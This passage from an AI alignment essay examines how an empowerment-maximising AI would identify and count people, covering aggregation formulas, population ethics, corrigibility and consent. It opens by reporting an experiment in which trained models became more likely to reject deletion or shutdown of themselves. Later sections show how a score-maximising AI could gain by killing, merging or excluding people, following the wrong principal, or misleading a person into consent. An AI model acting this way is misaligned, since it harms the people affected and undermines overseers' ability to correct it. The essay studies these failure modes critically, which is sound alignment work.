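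The training also changed what the models chose. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete every copy of those weights. But they accepted being shut down and having their own copy deleted in 74% of answers when an identical deployment would take over their work, compared with only 18% when the replacement was unrelated. Models trained to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject a proposal to end that process.

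These choices were hypothetical, and the models had no real power to prevent a shutdown. The choices still matter for altruistic empowerment because developers could change a model's answer about its own identity with a modest amount of training. An AI that relied on such answers to decide whom it was serving could likewise train the intended agent to identify with a much more powerful system, and then count that system's power as the agent's own.

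Another approach is to give up counting whole agents. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, treats an AI's identity as a pattern of information that different systems can carry to different degrees. He proposes that an AI should value the wellbeing of each system in proportion to how much of the AI's own pattern it carries. If the pattern consists of N independent and equally informative items, the share carried by system i is

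c(i) = (1/N) Σ 1/n(X),

where the sum runs over the items X that the system has, and n(X) is the number of systems that have each item. A thousand identical copies therefore carry a thousandth of the pattern each. If someone shuts down 999 of them, the last one carries all of it, so Hendrycks compares the shutdown to closing browser tabs. Copies that have gone their separate ways are another matter, because each may have memories that exist nowhere else.

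The formula also applies to Anna and Joanna. Suppose Ann's mind contained 100 such items when the surgeons divided it. At first each successor has all 100, so each carries half of the pattern. If Joanna later forgets 20 items, she carries 40% of the pattern, which is half of the 80 items she still shares with Anna. Anna carries 60%, because only she still has the other 20. The formula avoids the tie in Nozick's theory and doesn't reward duplication for its own sake.

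Hendrycks designed the formula for wellbeing and doesn't claim it is the final answer. If designers used it to weight empowerment instead, the score for Ann just after the operation would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 bits. If Joanna died, Anna would carry the whole pattern and the score would rise to 10. Joanna's death would still raise the score after the two had grown apart. Once Joanna had forgotten the 20 items, the score would be 7.6 bits with her alive and 10 without her. None of the memories she had formed since the operation would count, because they were never part of Ann.

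## Whose power is added up

An AI that serves more than one person has to combine their separate amounts of power into one score before it can compare a plan that helps Ann with one that helps Ben. Cannell left this step open in the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He thought it might require approximately solving the problem of how a society should make decisions, unless treating humanity as one coordinated agent was enough. Heitzig and Potham have since worked out a score in detail, but their formula assumes that the set of people stays the same.

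### One score for many people

The total that Heitzig and Potham's method gave for Ann and Ben earlier was the simplest case of a more general formula. With I as each person's power in bits, it is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over everyone in the set, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a positive number that sets how much priority the least powerful get. The earlier example, in which Ann had 3 bits, Ben had 1 and the total was about 0.68, used ξ = 1. If the AI moves one bit from Ann to Ben, so that each has 2 bits, P rises to 1.

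Heitzig and Potham justify the formula by listing properties that a fair score should have and proving that only this form has them all. Among these properties, anonymity means that P depends on how many people have each amount of power and not on who they are. Aversion to inequality requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their positions. A third property, which they call disempowerment focus, requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave P unchanged, because they want the most powerful people to count for very little.

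The proof first assumes that if Carl has the same power under two plans, the amount he has should not affect which plan is better. P must then depend on a sum of separate contributions, one from each person. The proof also assumes that delaying everybody's goals by the same time should not change the ranking of plans. Such a delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone's power, and only linear and exponential contributions leave the ranking unchanged. Of these, only −2^(−ξI) gives the required aversion to inequality. The logarithm converts the sum back into bits, so that one person's power over two unrelated matters adds up.

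Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 in an earlier version of this work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, to protect a person's last choice between two options. If Ann and Ben have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Ann loses her bit, her term alone is 1, so no gain to Ben can make up for her loss. Gains to two other people can make up for it. When three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If Ann drops to zero and the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls to 1.25 and P rises.

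The 2026 paper proves more generally that gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can't compensate for Ann's loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For this to hold with 8 billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. The experiment in the 2025 paper could not test any of these trade-offs because it involved only one simulated person.

### When the number of people changes

Heitzig and Potham expect problems with identifying who counts as human and, in very large settings, with population ethics, but they do not calculate the effect of changing the set of people. The figures below show the results of their formula, with ξ = 1, for sets of different sizes, alongside a plain sum of everyone's power.

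| Who is counted | P | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| One person with 2 bits | 2 | 2 |
| Two such people | 1 | 4 |
| Eight copies of such a person | −1 | 16 |
| Two independent people, counted as one agent with 4 bits | 4 | 4 |
| Two people, one of whom dies and leaves the set | 2 | 2 |
| Two people, one of whom dies and stays in the set at 0 bits | −0.32 | 2 |

For n people with I bits each, P = I − log₂ n. Whenever the population doubles, each person needs one more bit, or twice as many options, to keep P the same. Eight billion people with 20 bits each, or about a million options, give a P of −12.9. If only one person survives, still with 20 bits, P is 20. If nobody survives, the sum is zero and P is infinite.

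This follows from two of the axioms, without the formula. A newcomer with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, and P always rises with each person's power, so a newcomer with any less power lowers P. Disempowerment focus, which is meant to limit the influence of the very powerful, is the only axiom that compares populations of different sizes, so it also makes every birth count as a loss.

A death can raise or lower P, depending on whether the AI still counts the dead person. If two people have 2 bits each and one dies, removing the dead person from the set raises P from 1 to 2, which gives the AI a reason to kill. Keeping the dead person in the set at 0 bits lowers P from 1 to −0.32. The plain sum of bits falls from 4 to 2 in both cases.

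Heitzig and Potham's formula for scoring a whole future has the same weakness. It combines the values of P at successive moments much as P combines the power of different people. With its parameters set to 1 and no discounting, one year at P = 2 scores 2, and two such years score 1. A future that ends sooner therefore scores higher, unless the designers count the time afterwards as time in which people have no power.

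An AI that maximised the plain sum would have a reason to copy people, while one that maximised P would have a reason to prevent copying. But people could still gain by copying themselves. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI would usually divide resources equally. Suppose Ann and Ben share 18 units, each worth one bit to whoever holds it. They get 9 each. If Ann makes seven copies of herself, each of the nine people gets 2 units, and the eight Anns hold 16 of the 18.

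The result depends on whether the copies count as separate people, and programs would be hard to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that one AI system may fill many roles, which makes it hard to tell where one being with its own interests ends and another begins. The report mainly counts units that have particular social or economic relationships and a fairly coherent point of view. If an AI added a trillion such minds to a set of 8 billion humans, humans would make up less than 1% of the total.

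Merging causes the opposite problem. Counting two independent people with 2 bits each as one agent with 4 bits raises P from 1 to 4, although neither person can do anything new. Merging 8 billion independent people with 20 bits each would raise P from −12.9 to 160 billion. An AI that could choose how to describe people could therefore raise P far more by merging them than by helping anyone.

We could try to remove the effect of population size by averaging the terms 2^(−I) before taking the logarithm. One person with 2 bits, two such people and eight copies would then all score 2. However, Ann with 3 bits and Ben with 1 would together score about 1.68, while Ann alone would score 3, so the AI would still benefit if Ben disappeared.

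### The same problems in population ethics

Philosophers have long struggled to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The simplest theory, total utilitarianism, adds up everyone's welfare. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains that this leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with very good lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

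A plain sum of power has the same consequence. A million people with 30 bits each (about a billion options) have 30 million bits in total, while 31 million people with 1 bit each have 31 million. An AI that maximised the sum would choose the second population, in which each person has only two options.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes an argument that reaches this conclusion by steps that each look reasonable. The argument starts with a population whose lives are all very good and adds some people whose lives are less good but still worth living, which does not seem to make things worse. The next step makes everyone equal, at a level slightly above the new average but below the original one. This seems to be an improvement, yet the original people are worse off than at the start. Repeating the steps often enough leads to an enormous population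 with lives barely worth living.

P avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because adding anyone lowers P, so the first step of the argument fails. But this has the unpleasant consequence that P is slightly higher if the AI creates one person who can't influence anything than if it creates 1,025 people with about a thousand options each. The person with no power adds 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, while the others, with 10 bits of power each, add 1/1,024 per person, or 1,025/1,024 in total. Philosophers call a similar result about welfare, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones, the Sadistic Conclusion.

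A compromise is to choose a critical level c and add up I − c. With c = 5 bits, a newcomer with 8 bits raises the total by 3 and one with 2 bits lowers it by 3, so an AI could not raise the total by adding people who have one choice each. But a thousand people with 4 bits each would score −1,000, which is worse than the −5 for one person with no power. *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022) notes that critical-level theories of welfare face a similar choice, since they imply the Repugnant Conclusion if the level is zero and a "Very Sadistic Conclusion" if it is higher.

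A more ingenious formula might do better, within limits. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proves that no ranking can avoid strengthened versions of both conclusions and also satisfy three further conditions, including that critical levels exist in at least a weak sense. P has no such level, because no finite amount of power is enough for a newcomer to leave P unchanged. The theorem is about welfare, but an AI that compares populations of different sizes by their power faces the same choice between rankings.

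### A fixed list and the people born later

Designers could avoid most of these calculations by giving the AI a permanent list of people. If copies don't count as the people on the list, the AI gains nothing by making them. It can't improve its score by removing the weakest either, because anyone who dies stays on the list at 0 bits.

This protection can be excessive. Cannell thought that an AI might tolerate some suicides because they would hardly lower humanity's total. With 8 billion people at 20 bits each, one death lowers P by only 0.0002. But the AI has to compare this loss with the loss of power that preventing the death would cause. Taking one bit from someone with 20, which halves her options, adds 2^(−20) to the sum, while a death adds almost 1, so the AI would be willing to halve the options of about a million people to prevent a single suicide.

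A fixed list is much worse for those born later. For example, a couple might have 10 bits each and lose 1 bit each by raising a child. If only the parents are on the list, having the child lowers P from 9 to 8, so the AI has a reason to discourage them. Once everyone on the list has died, nothing that happens to their descendants changes P, and the AI has no reason to help anybody.

Cannell foresaw this opposition to reproduction and expected it to weaken as the AI's target became broader. He is right for a plain sum, since the parents' total falls from 20 bits to 18, but counting a child with 5 bits raises the total to 23. With P, counting the child strengthens the AI's opposition, because P falls from 9 to about 4.83.

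The designers might instead put future children on the list at 0 bits until they are born. In this example, P would rise from about zero to 4.83 at the birth, giving the AI a reason to bring every possible child on the list into existence. Or they might add each child at birth and have the AI ignore later additions when it plans. The AI would then help children who already existed but would treat a pregnancy only as a loss to the parents.

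Heitzig and Potham mention that their score could also limit an AI that mainly pursues something else. The AI could do anything that did not reduce people's aggregate power in the long run. But if the set of people counted grew with the population, the AI could break this rule just by helping people have children, unless everyone's power increased fast enough to compensate.

Anonymity creates a different danger when newcomers count. If Ann dies and a stranger with the same power takes her place in the set, P does not change, so an AI that maximised P would have no reason to avoid replacing her. Anonymity also simplifies the AI's calculation, because it can add up the power of whoever exists at each moment without working out which of them is Ann. It would still have to track her far enough into the future to predict which goals she will attain.

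Heitzig and Potham also describe a version that first combines each person's power over her lifetime and then combines the lifetimes. An AI using it would have to recognise Ann at every later date. But this version would not necessarily make her irreplaceable, because the two versions give the same total when all the parameters that control aversion to inequality and uncertainty are 1 and the AI discounts everyone's future alike.

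### Power that people have only together

Adding up individual power can miss things that people can do only as a group. With a million and one voters and two candidates, one person's vote decides the result in about one in 1,250 elections if everyone else votes by coin toss. Suppose an AI replaces the election with a single coin toss. In the simple version of Heitzig and Potham's measure, with the two results as the only goals and ζ = 2, each voter loses only about 0.002 bits. P falls by the same amount, because everyone has lost equally. But together the voters could have chosen either candidate, and now they can't choose at all. If we treat them as one agent, their power falls from 1 bit to −1.

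In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest that P could also include the power of every group to attain its collective goals, but they do not develop the idea. Including groups would give the AI a reason to preserve the election, but there would be very many groups to measure. Three people form seven groups, counting each person alone as a group, and thirty people form more than a billion.

The score would also depend on which groups the designers recognised. If two independent people have 2 bits each, counting the pair as a third member with 4 bits lowers P from 1 to 0.83. The AI could raise its score by recognising fewer groups, just as it could by recognising fewer individuals.

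### Who belongs to the set

Cannell's list of possible beneficiaries includes animals, aliens, dead people, fictional beings and even the Earth. He points out that some people already care about all of these and suggests that a broad conception of agency would be more robust in the long term.

Some of the examples don't suit an AI that maximises empowerment. Carrying out a dead person's wishes, for example by executing her will, serves her goals but gives her no power. A fictional detective likewise can't act in the real world. The Earth would need an action channel, and if the AI treated the weather as the Earth's actions, it could empower the Earth by leaving people more exposed to storms.

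Animals can act, but including them in P would lead the AI to spend nearly all its effort on insects. A beetle with 2 bits contributes 1/4 to the sum, as much as 262,144 people with 20 bits each. Giving the beetle one more bit would therefore improve the score as much as giving one more bit to each of those people. A plain sum would not have this bias, but it would value an extra bit for a beetle as much as an extra bit for a person.

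Even the beetle's 2 bits depend on what the designers count as its possible goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that specifying the goals leaves room for distortion and manipulation, for example because some goals come in many more variations than others.

Cannell also suggests defining agents as systems that maintain power over the future. This might help an AI find people in its world model, but it would be a dangerous rule for deciding whom to serve, because someone who lost enough power would no longer qualify. Suppose the AI counts anyone with at least 1 bit of power, and Ann has 3 bits and Ben has 1.2. P is then about 0.84. If the AI reduces Ben's power to 0.9 bits, it no longer counts him, and P rises to 3.

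Steven Byrnes raised a psychological version of this objection in a comment on Cannell's essay. A person who finds another's helplessness unpleasant may help him, but she may also avoid thinking about him, or dehumanise him so that he is no longer among those she cares about. Byrnes could not see how to train an AI to reliably choose to help. Cannell replied that he was not proposing to train an AI in that way. But an AI with P built in could have the same incentive, without any feelings about Ben, if it had some influence over the rule for membership.

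With a plain sum, the AI would have an incentive to count things like drawbridge levers and thermostats as people, because every additional member with some power would raise its score.

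## Whether a capable AI would solve the problem, and proposals that avoid it

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell accepts that keeping track of people is difficult, but he argues that nearly every technical objection to altruistic empowerment, in which an AI empowers people, also applies to an AI that empowers itself. If he is right, either no AI can solve the problem of identity, in which case we have less to fear from selfish AI, or some AI can, and its designers can apply the solution to people.

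The argument has four premises. A selfish AI that plans far ahead has to find itself in every future it predicts. It can reuse much of what it learns about itself to model others. Agency is such a general concept that it is fairly easy to recognise. Any utility function about people, whether or not it involves empowerment, requires some way to recognise those people later.

The last premise is true of many ordinary goals. An AI that has to keep Ann healthy for thirty years must know which future patient is Ann, so making her health the goal instead of her empowerment would not remove the problem. The other premises are weaker, because an AI can identify itself by a method that doesn't work for identifying anyone else.

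### Finding oneself and finding someone else

Suppose a room contains ten robot arms and an AI controls one of them without knowing which. It can find out by sending ten random up-or-down commands and comparing each arm's movements with what it sent. Its own arm follows the whole sequence, whereas any other arm, if it moves at random, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. Cannell mentions that children recognise themselves in mirrors by about the age of two, which generally requires understanding that their actions control a body.

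An AI can't run this test for Ann, because it can't send commands from her brain. It could ask her to raise her arm, but a voice-controlled robot would raise its arm too. The AI has to infer from observation which movements come from her decisions.

Cannell expects a capable AI to model a person by starting with its model of itself, as chess players do with an opponent, and adjusting that model as it learns about the person. He notes that poker players have to allow for some differences between themselves and their opponents, and that expert play in rock-paper-scissors depends entirely on modelling the other player's strategy. He adds that people rely too much on themselves as a model and so overestimate how many others agree with them.

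An AI's model of itself could be a poor starting point for questions of identity. A program can stop for a month, move to another machine and start again in two places. If an AI thinks it would survive all this, it may assume that Ann would too, and it is hard to say what evidence would correct that assumption.

Experience alone can correct an AI's mistakes about what it controls, but not its mistakes about whom it is empowering. If an AI thinks it controls a robot that someone has unplugged, its plans fail and it learns of its mistake. If it mistakes Ben for Ann, the person it is meant to empower, its plans still succeed, because Ben gains power as it predicted. Practice won't make the AI better at identifying Ann unless somebody who knows who she is checks its answers.

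In fairness to Cannell, even a selfish AI can test only which body it controls now. To identify itself in a forecast for 2060, it needs an identity criterion, just as an altruistic AI does, but nobody else's interests depend on whether the selfish AI's criterion is right.

Cannell bases his claim that agency is easy to recognise on Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency. As with the other formal tests, even a perfect version would only produce a shortlist, and the AI would still have to pick out Ann.

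### Predicting successors and choosing among them

A more capable AI would make better forecasts. Suppose it correctly predicts that in 2050 a machine will scan Ann's brain, destroying it, and run the scan as a program. The program will talk like Ann and call itself Ann. Her husband will believe that the program is Ann, but her sister won't.

Let H₁ be the rule that Ann survives only if her organism does, and H₂ the rule that she survives if her psychology continues in the program. If the rules disagree only about who counts as Ann, they imply the same observations. Any evidence D is then equally probable under both, and Bayes' rule gives

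P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = P(H₁) / P(H₂).

An AI that starts out undecided between the rules will stay undecided no matter how much it observes or how accurately. Evidence could help answer related questions, such as whether the program has experiences, but someone could accept that it does and still deny that it is Ann.

The AI could observe what people think about the matter, but this helps only if the designers have already decided that people's opinions determine who counts, and whose opinions to use. Suppose that 60 of the 100 people in a village upload their minds. All the uploads believe that they are the original villagers, and the 40 who stayed behind all disagree. If the AI polls everyone, 60% will say that the uploads are villagers and so had a right to vote, but if it polls only the 40, they will all say that it was right to exclude the uploads. The AI could avoid this circularity by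 polling all 100 people before anyone uploads, but then people who had never met an upload would decide the question for everyone.

Cannell's exchange with JenniferRM concerned the same gap. She was the commenter who worried about half-preserved and mutilated people. Cannell blamed that outcome on a failure to recognise people's later selves, which he called a real issue, but one that any design has to deal with "regardless of the utility function". Despite her worry, JenniferRM considered his proposal real progress, since she thought the likely alternative was an AI that would kill everyone.

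Cannell's reply follows from his premise about convergence, but it makes the case for empowerment hard to test. Whenever an AI that maximised empowerment produced something terrible, a defender could conclude that it had empowered the wrong thing. To make the claim testable, Cannell would have to name an identity criterion in advance, so that we could ask whether an AI using it would produce good futures.

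JenniferRM also doubted that people have utility functions at all. She pointed out that people often accept series of bets that are certain to lose them money, which nobody with consistent preferences would do. Another commenter asked what empowerment would be for someone who wants conflicting things at different times. Cannell answered that one can estimate empowerment without a utility function, for anything that has an output channel. That is true of the formula, but his reply to JenniferRM relies on Ann having a utility function. Without one, there is nothing for her power to converge with, and the limit can't guarantee that she would accept the result.

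### How to empower a turtle

Steven Byrnes's question about how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle was part of a wider argument about concepts. He thinks an AI would learn the concept of empowerment from associations and examples, mostly of people helping other people in everyday life. That concept would give the AI no clear method for unfamiliar cases, and no clear reason to develop one.

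Cannell replies that designers would build the measure in, which partly answers this. With a formula, we can at least compare ways of spending the money. Suppose the turtle can reach eight places in its tank, giving it 3 bits of empowerment. A pond with 1,024 places would give it 10 bits. A brain implant that let it order goods by computer might give it 30, and replacing its brain with a much larger network trained on recordings of the old one might give it 100.

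The formula ranks these options, but it doesn't determine which of the resulting creatures is still the turtle. Few people would have a firm opinion about that, and we can't ask the turtle. Byrnes's objection therefore still applies in a different form, because the designers have a formula for empowerment but only everyday examples of what it means to remain the same animal.

People are easier to help than turtles because we can ask them what matters to them. But our experience of survival also comes from everyday life, and that experience becomes less useful the more an AI can change us. If an AI could make someone a million times more powerful, that person would be in much the same position as the turtle.

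Byrnes suggested that researchers should work out the formula for empowerment themselves, invent a new word for it and train the AI on many worked examples. They could treat identity the same way, labelling an example in which a woman loses her memory "same person" and one in which a program learns to imitate her letters "different person". Philosophers disagree about uploading, so the researchers would have to choose that label themselves, but critics could then at least see what they had chosen.

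### Goals that mention nobody

Cannell's claim that the problem arises whatever the utility function is too broad. An AI that maximises the number of paperclips has to recognise paperclips. It would predict what people do, since they might interfere, but it would never have to decide which person was Ann. It wouldn't even have to decide whether its successor was the same AI, as long as the successor made paperclips.

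A more attractive goal of this kind is to maximise happiness, whoever feels it. If Ann's happiness is 6 units a year and she lives for ten more years, the total is 60. If she dies painlessly after five years and an equally happy stranger takes her place for the remaining five, the total is still 60. The AI can calculate both totals without an identity criterion, but only because its goal counts replacing Ann as no worse than keeping her alive.

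An AI whose goal is happiness in general would not need to follow one person through time, but it would still have to find out which systems feel anything and how many there are. If a program with 6 units of happiness runs on two machines in perfect sync, the total could be 6 or 12, depending on whether the two runs count as one mind or two.

Few people want only such impersonal things. A father wants his own son to be happy, and a stranger's equal happiness would not make up for losing him. An AI that served the father would have to recognise the son, even if it used a perfect model of the father's values and never calculated anyone's empowerment. Cannell's claim therefore holds for the values of nearly everyone an AI might serve, though not for every utility function.

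### A person who can correct the AI

If designers can't be sure that an AI will recognise the right people, they could make it corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. Cannell considers corrigibility useful only if the AI doesn't start with the correct utility function. An AI that tracks the wrong agent has the wrong utility function, so the problem of identity is a reason to want corrigibility even by his standard.

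*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. The designers name a principal, the person in charge, and the AI tries to keep her able to understand, guide, change and stop it. Potham and Harms call this empowerment, but it is mainly power over the AI and its effects. In one of their examples, an AI notices an open refrigerator. It closes the door and tells the principal, because she can still let the food get warm later if closing the door was a mistake, but she can't reverse the spoilage that may result from leaving it open.

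An AI of this kind has to know whose orders to follow now, but it doesn't have to find Ann in a forecast for 2060 to calculate a score. If it starts to treat some program as her successor, she can object. But if it has already accepted the program as Ann, it will follow the program's orders and ignore hers, so she can't correct this mistake as she could many others. A stop button that doesn't check who is pressing it would avoid this problem, but it would also let anyone stop the AI.

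Supporters of the approach generally assume that someone has already settled who the principal is. Max Harms's definition of corrigibility in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* starts with an AI and a person or group whom "we've also identified" as being in charge. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* leaves open which people may correct the AI and assumes for simplicity that it obeys whoever is currently interacting with it, which would make a burglar using Ann's computer the principal.

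Formal work has a similar gap. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a version of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. These guarantees do not cover how an AI recognises its overseer.

Potham and Harms plan to compare several ways for an AI to represent its principal, including a long conversation, a written description, changes to the model's weights and an external memory. They would test each for accuracy, stability and resistance to manipulation. These methods mostly store what the AI knows about Ann. A description helps the AI recognise her only while it still fits her, so someone has to decide when to update it and when to conclude that the person is someone else.

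### Which Ann gives the orders?

Even if only one person gives the AI orders, she may change her mind. Harms (2024), in *5. Open Corrigibility Questions*, asks why an AI should obey today's principal when she contradicts yesterday's. A later essay, *Why should corrigible agents favor the present*, examines a case in which the principal orders apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday.

The essay distinguishes three things that "the principal" could mean. If it means the principal at a fixed date, such as noon on 1 January 2026, the AI will ignore every later correction. If it means the principal at a fixed distance from the present, such as 24 hours ago, someone has to choose the distance. With a distance of zero, the AI would do nothing, because every command takes time to arrive. The essay therefore prefers the third meaning, a whole person who persists through time, but concedes that this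 doesn't determine which command prevails when she contradicts herself.

If an AI gave every command equal weight, a principal who ordered apples on each of 364 days and then asked for oranges would have to repeat that request 364 times before it outnumbered the old one. According to the essay, a later command must therefore eventually prevail, although the AI may take some time to respond. This explains the apples and oranges only because we already know that the same woman made both requests.

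Suppose instead that someone brainwashes Ann on Monday night. If the AI regards the woman who speaks on Tuesday as its principal, it will obey her despite the brainwashing. If it refuses because she is no longer Ann, it is using an identity criterion to decide when it may disobey. An AI built only to remain correctable would have less reason to brainwash her itself, since it gains nothing from a principal who wants more power. But it would face the same choice if another person, or dementia, changed her.

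One way to avoid the choice is to make an office the principal, such as the medical director of a hospital. When one director retires, the hospital's records identify the successor, so nobody has to compare their memories or bodies. However, the AI might influence the appointment, and the power would belong to the director rather than the patients. Potham and Harms leave control by a team or a whole society for later research, and Harms had already listed as an open question whether a team can be a principal.

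The approach is also largely untested. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms in October 2025, essentially no experiments had followed the original proposal. Harms has since withdrawn the mathematical definition of power he first suggested, because it would have rewarded an AI for ruining the world. He also argues in *0. CAST*, the overview of his proposal, that training an AI to be corrigible as one aim among many is probably a bad idea. If so, designers can't add corrigibility to an empowerment objective and expect it to catch every mistake.

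### Asking first

JenniferRM proposed that an AI should never act on a person without permission. She thought "pure empowerment" would improve if the AI behaved like Clippy, the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office, and offered its help before giving it. Asking first would protect people who want less power than they could have. It would also reduce the need for an identity criterion, because Ann could decide for herself whether she would survive a proposed change. The AI would only have to identify her as she is before the change.

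Permission has to be a strict condition. If it only adds to the score, the AI will override a refusal whenever it expects enough power in return. But even a strict condition gives the AI a reason to obtain permission by any means that works, including the clever words Cannell expects it to use. Suppose Ann would refuse a change if she thought it over, but each wording of the request has a 1% chance of misleading her into agreeing. Among 1,000 possible wordings, about ten would mislead her, and an AI that could predict her reactions could identify them.

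Permission for each change also doesn't amount to permission for all of them together. On Monday Ann might agree to become slightly more ambitious, and on Tuesday the more ambitious Ann might agree to go further. Nobody has asked Monday's Ann about the person she will be a year later. If the AI showed her the whole sequence at the start and let her forbid it, she would be deciding for all the later Anns. Asking for permission therefore doesn't settle which version of a person has the authority to decide.

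The AI would also need a rule about whom to ask. If it may act only when everyone affected agrees, and each person agrees independently with probability 0.99, a plan that affects 100 people has about a 37% chance of approval, and one that affects 1,000 people has about a 0.004% chance. Infants, people in comas and turtles can't give permission, so somebody would have to speak for them.

### Short horizons and learned values

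An AI could avoid many puzzles about identity by not planning far ahead. If a person keeps 99.98% of her mind from one day to the next, as in an earlier example, she keeps 99.4% of it over thirty days. Unless something drastic happens to her, an AI that looks thirty days ahead will get the same answer whether it follows her body, her memories or her character.

But Cannell's argument that power can stand in for value requires a long horizon. He suggested that designers could adjust the AI's discount rate to match that of people, but warned that plans for gaining power and plans for gaining value diverge if the adjustment goes too far. An AI with a short horizon also ignores what happens after it. If the AI looks only thirty days ahead, it may encourage Ann to take out a ruinous loan that she must repay on day 31, because the money gives her more options on day 30.

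Cannell's preferred mixture uses learned values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. This doesn't make the problem of identity any easier, because it relies on empowerment in the period when people may change, copy themselves or merge. The opposite mixture, with empowerment for the next month and learned values for the next century, would let the AI measure empowerment only while identity was fairly clear. But it would require the long-term model of human values that Cannell hoped to avoid, and that model would have to identify the father's son decades from now.

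Cannell hopes that the AI will eventually step aside. He thinks one of the more plausible outcomes is that, once people have uploaded their minds, the AI will conclude that they can use its computers better than it can and give them the computers. After that, it would no longer have to keep track of anyone. But it would have to identify people correctly when it handed the computers over. If it gave them to programs that only resembled the people it served, there might be nobody left with the power to correct the mistake.

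### Sampling futures instead of maximising

The objection that identity is only a constraint on the search for power assumes that the AI searches for the highest score. When Cannell sketched his limit in the comments, he described a different kind of planner. It chooses at random among the futures that its world model predicts, with chances that depend on both probability and score:

chance of choosing w ∝ p(w) × V(w).

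Here p(w) is the probability that the model gives to the future w, V(w) is that future's score, and ∝ means "is proportional to". To maximise empowerment, the AI would use power as the score. Cannell intended this method to stop a planner from seeking out errors in its own utility function.

Suppose an AI considers three kinds of future for Ann. Ordinary help has a probability of 0.9 and a score of 10, and excellent help has a probability of 0.0999 and a score of 20. In the third, which has a probability of 0.0001, a machine replaces Ann and the AI mistakes it for her, giving a score of 100. A planner that maximised the score would always choose the third. Cannell's method weights each future by its probability times its score. The third has a weight of 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, compared with 9 for ordinary help and about 2 for excellent help, so the AI chooses it about once in 1,100 decisions.

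The drawback is that the AI also chooses excellent help only 18% of the time. Its designers could make it more ambitious by raising the score to a power k before multiplying:

| k | Ordinary help | Excellent help | Machine mistaken for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | 23% | 71% |

As k increases, the AI at first becomes more likely to choose excellent help, but at higher values it mostly chooses the machine. Even at k = 1, an AI that made 1,000 independent decisions of this kind would have about a 60% chance of choosing the machine at least once.

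The protection also depends on the mistaken future being improbable. Suppose machines that imitate people become so common that this future has a probability of 0.1, while ordinary help has 0.8 and excellent help 0.1. The weights are then 10, 8 and 2, and the AI chooses the machine half the time even at k = 1. Sampling therefore gives the least protection in a world full of copies and imitations, where the AI most needs a reliable identity criterion.

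### Looking for the people who started the AI

In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed PreDCA, a scheme in which the AI identifies its users as part of its own calculation. The AI looks for its "precursors", the agents whose choices determined whether it would run. It then picks out the human users among them, infers what they want and helps them get it. If Ann switched the AI on and it would never have run without her, she is a precursor, but a neighbour who played no part is not.

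This approach has an advantage over a label in a program, because the AI can change what a label applies to but not who switched it on. However, the AI needs a further rule to select Ann, because many other people made choices that affected whether it would run. They include the engineer who designed its chips, the manager who approved the budget and Ann's grandmother, who decided to have children.

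Kosoy's scheme infers what the users want, so it is an alternative to altruistic empowerment. Designers could borrow only the part that identifies the user, and have the AI empower the person who switched it on. If Ann switched it on, the AI could identify her on that day, but it would still need an identity criterion to find her later. It could avoid needing one by serving only the wishes Ann had when she switched it on, but then it would ignore any later change in them.
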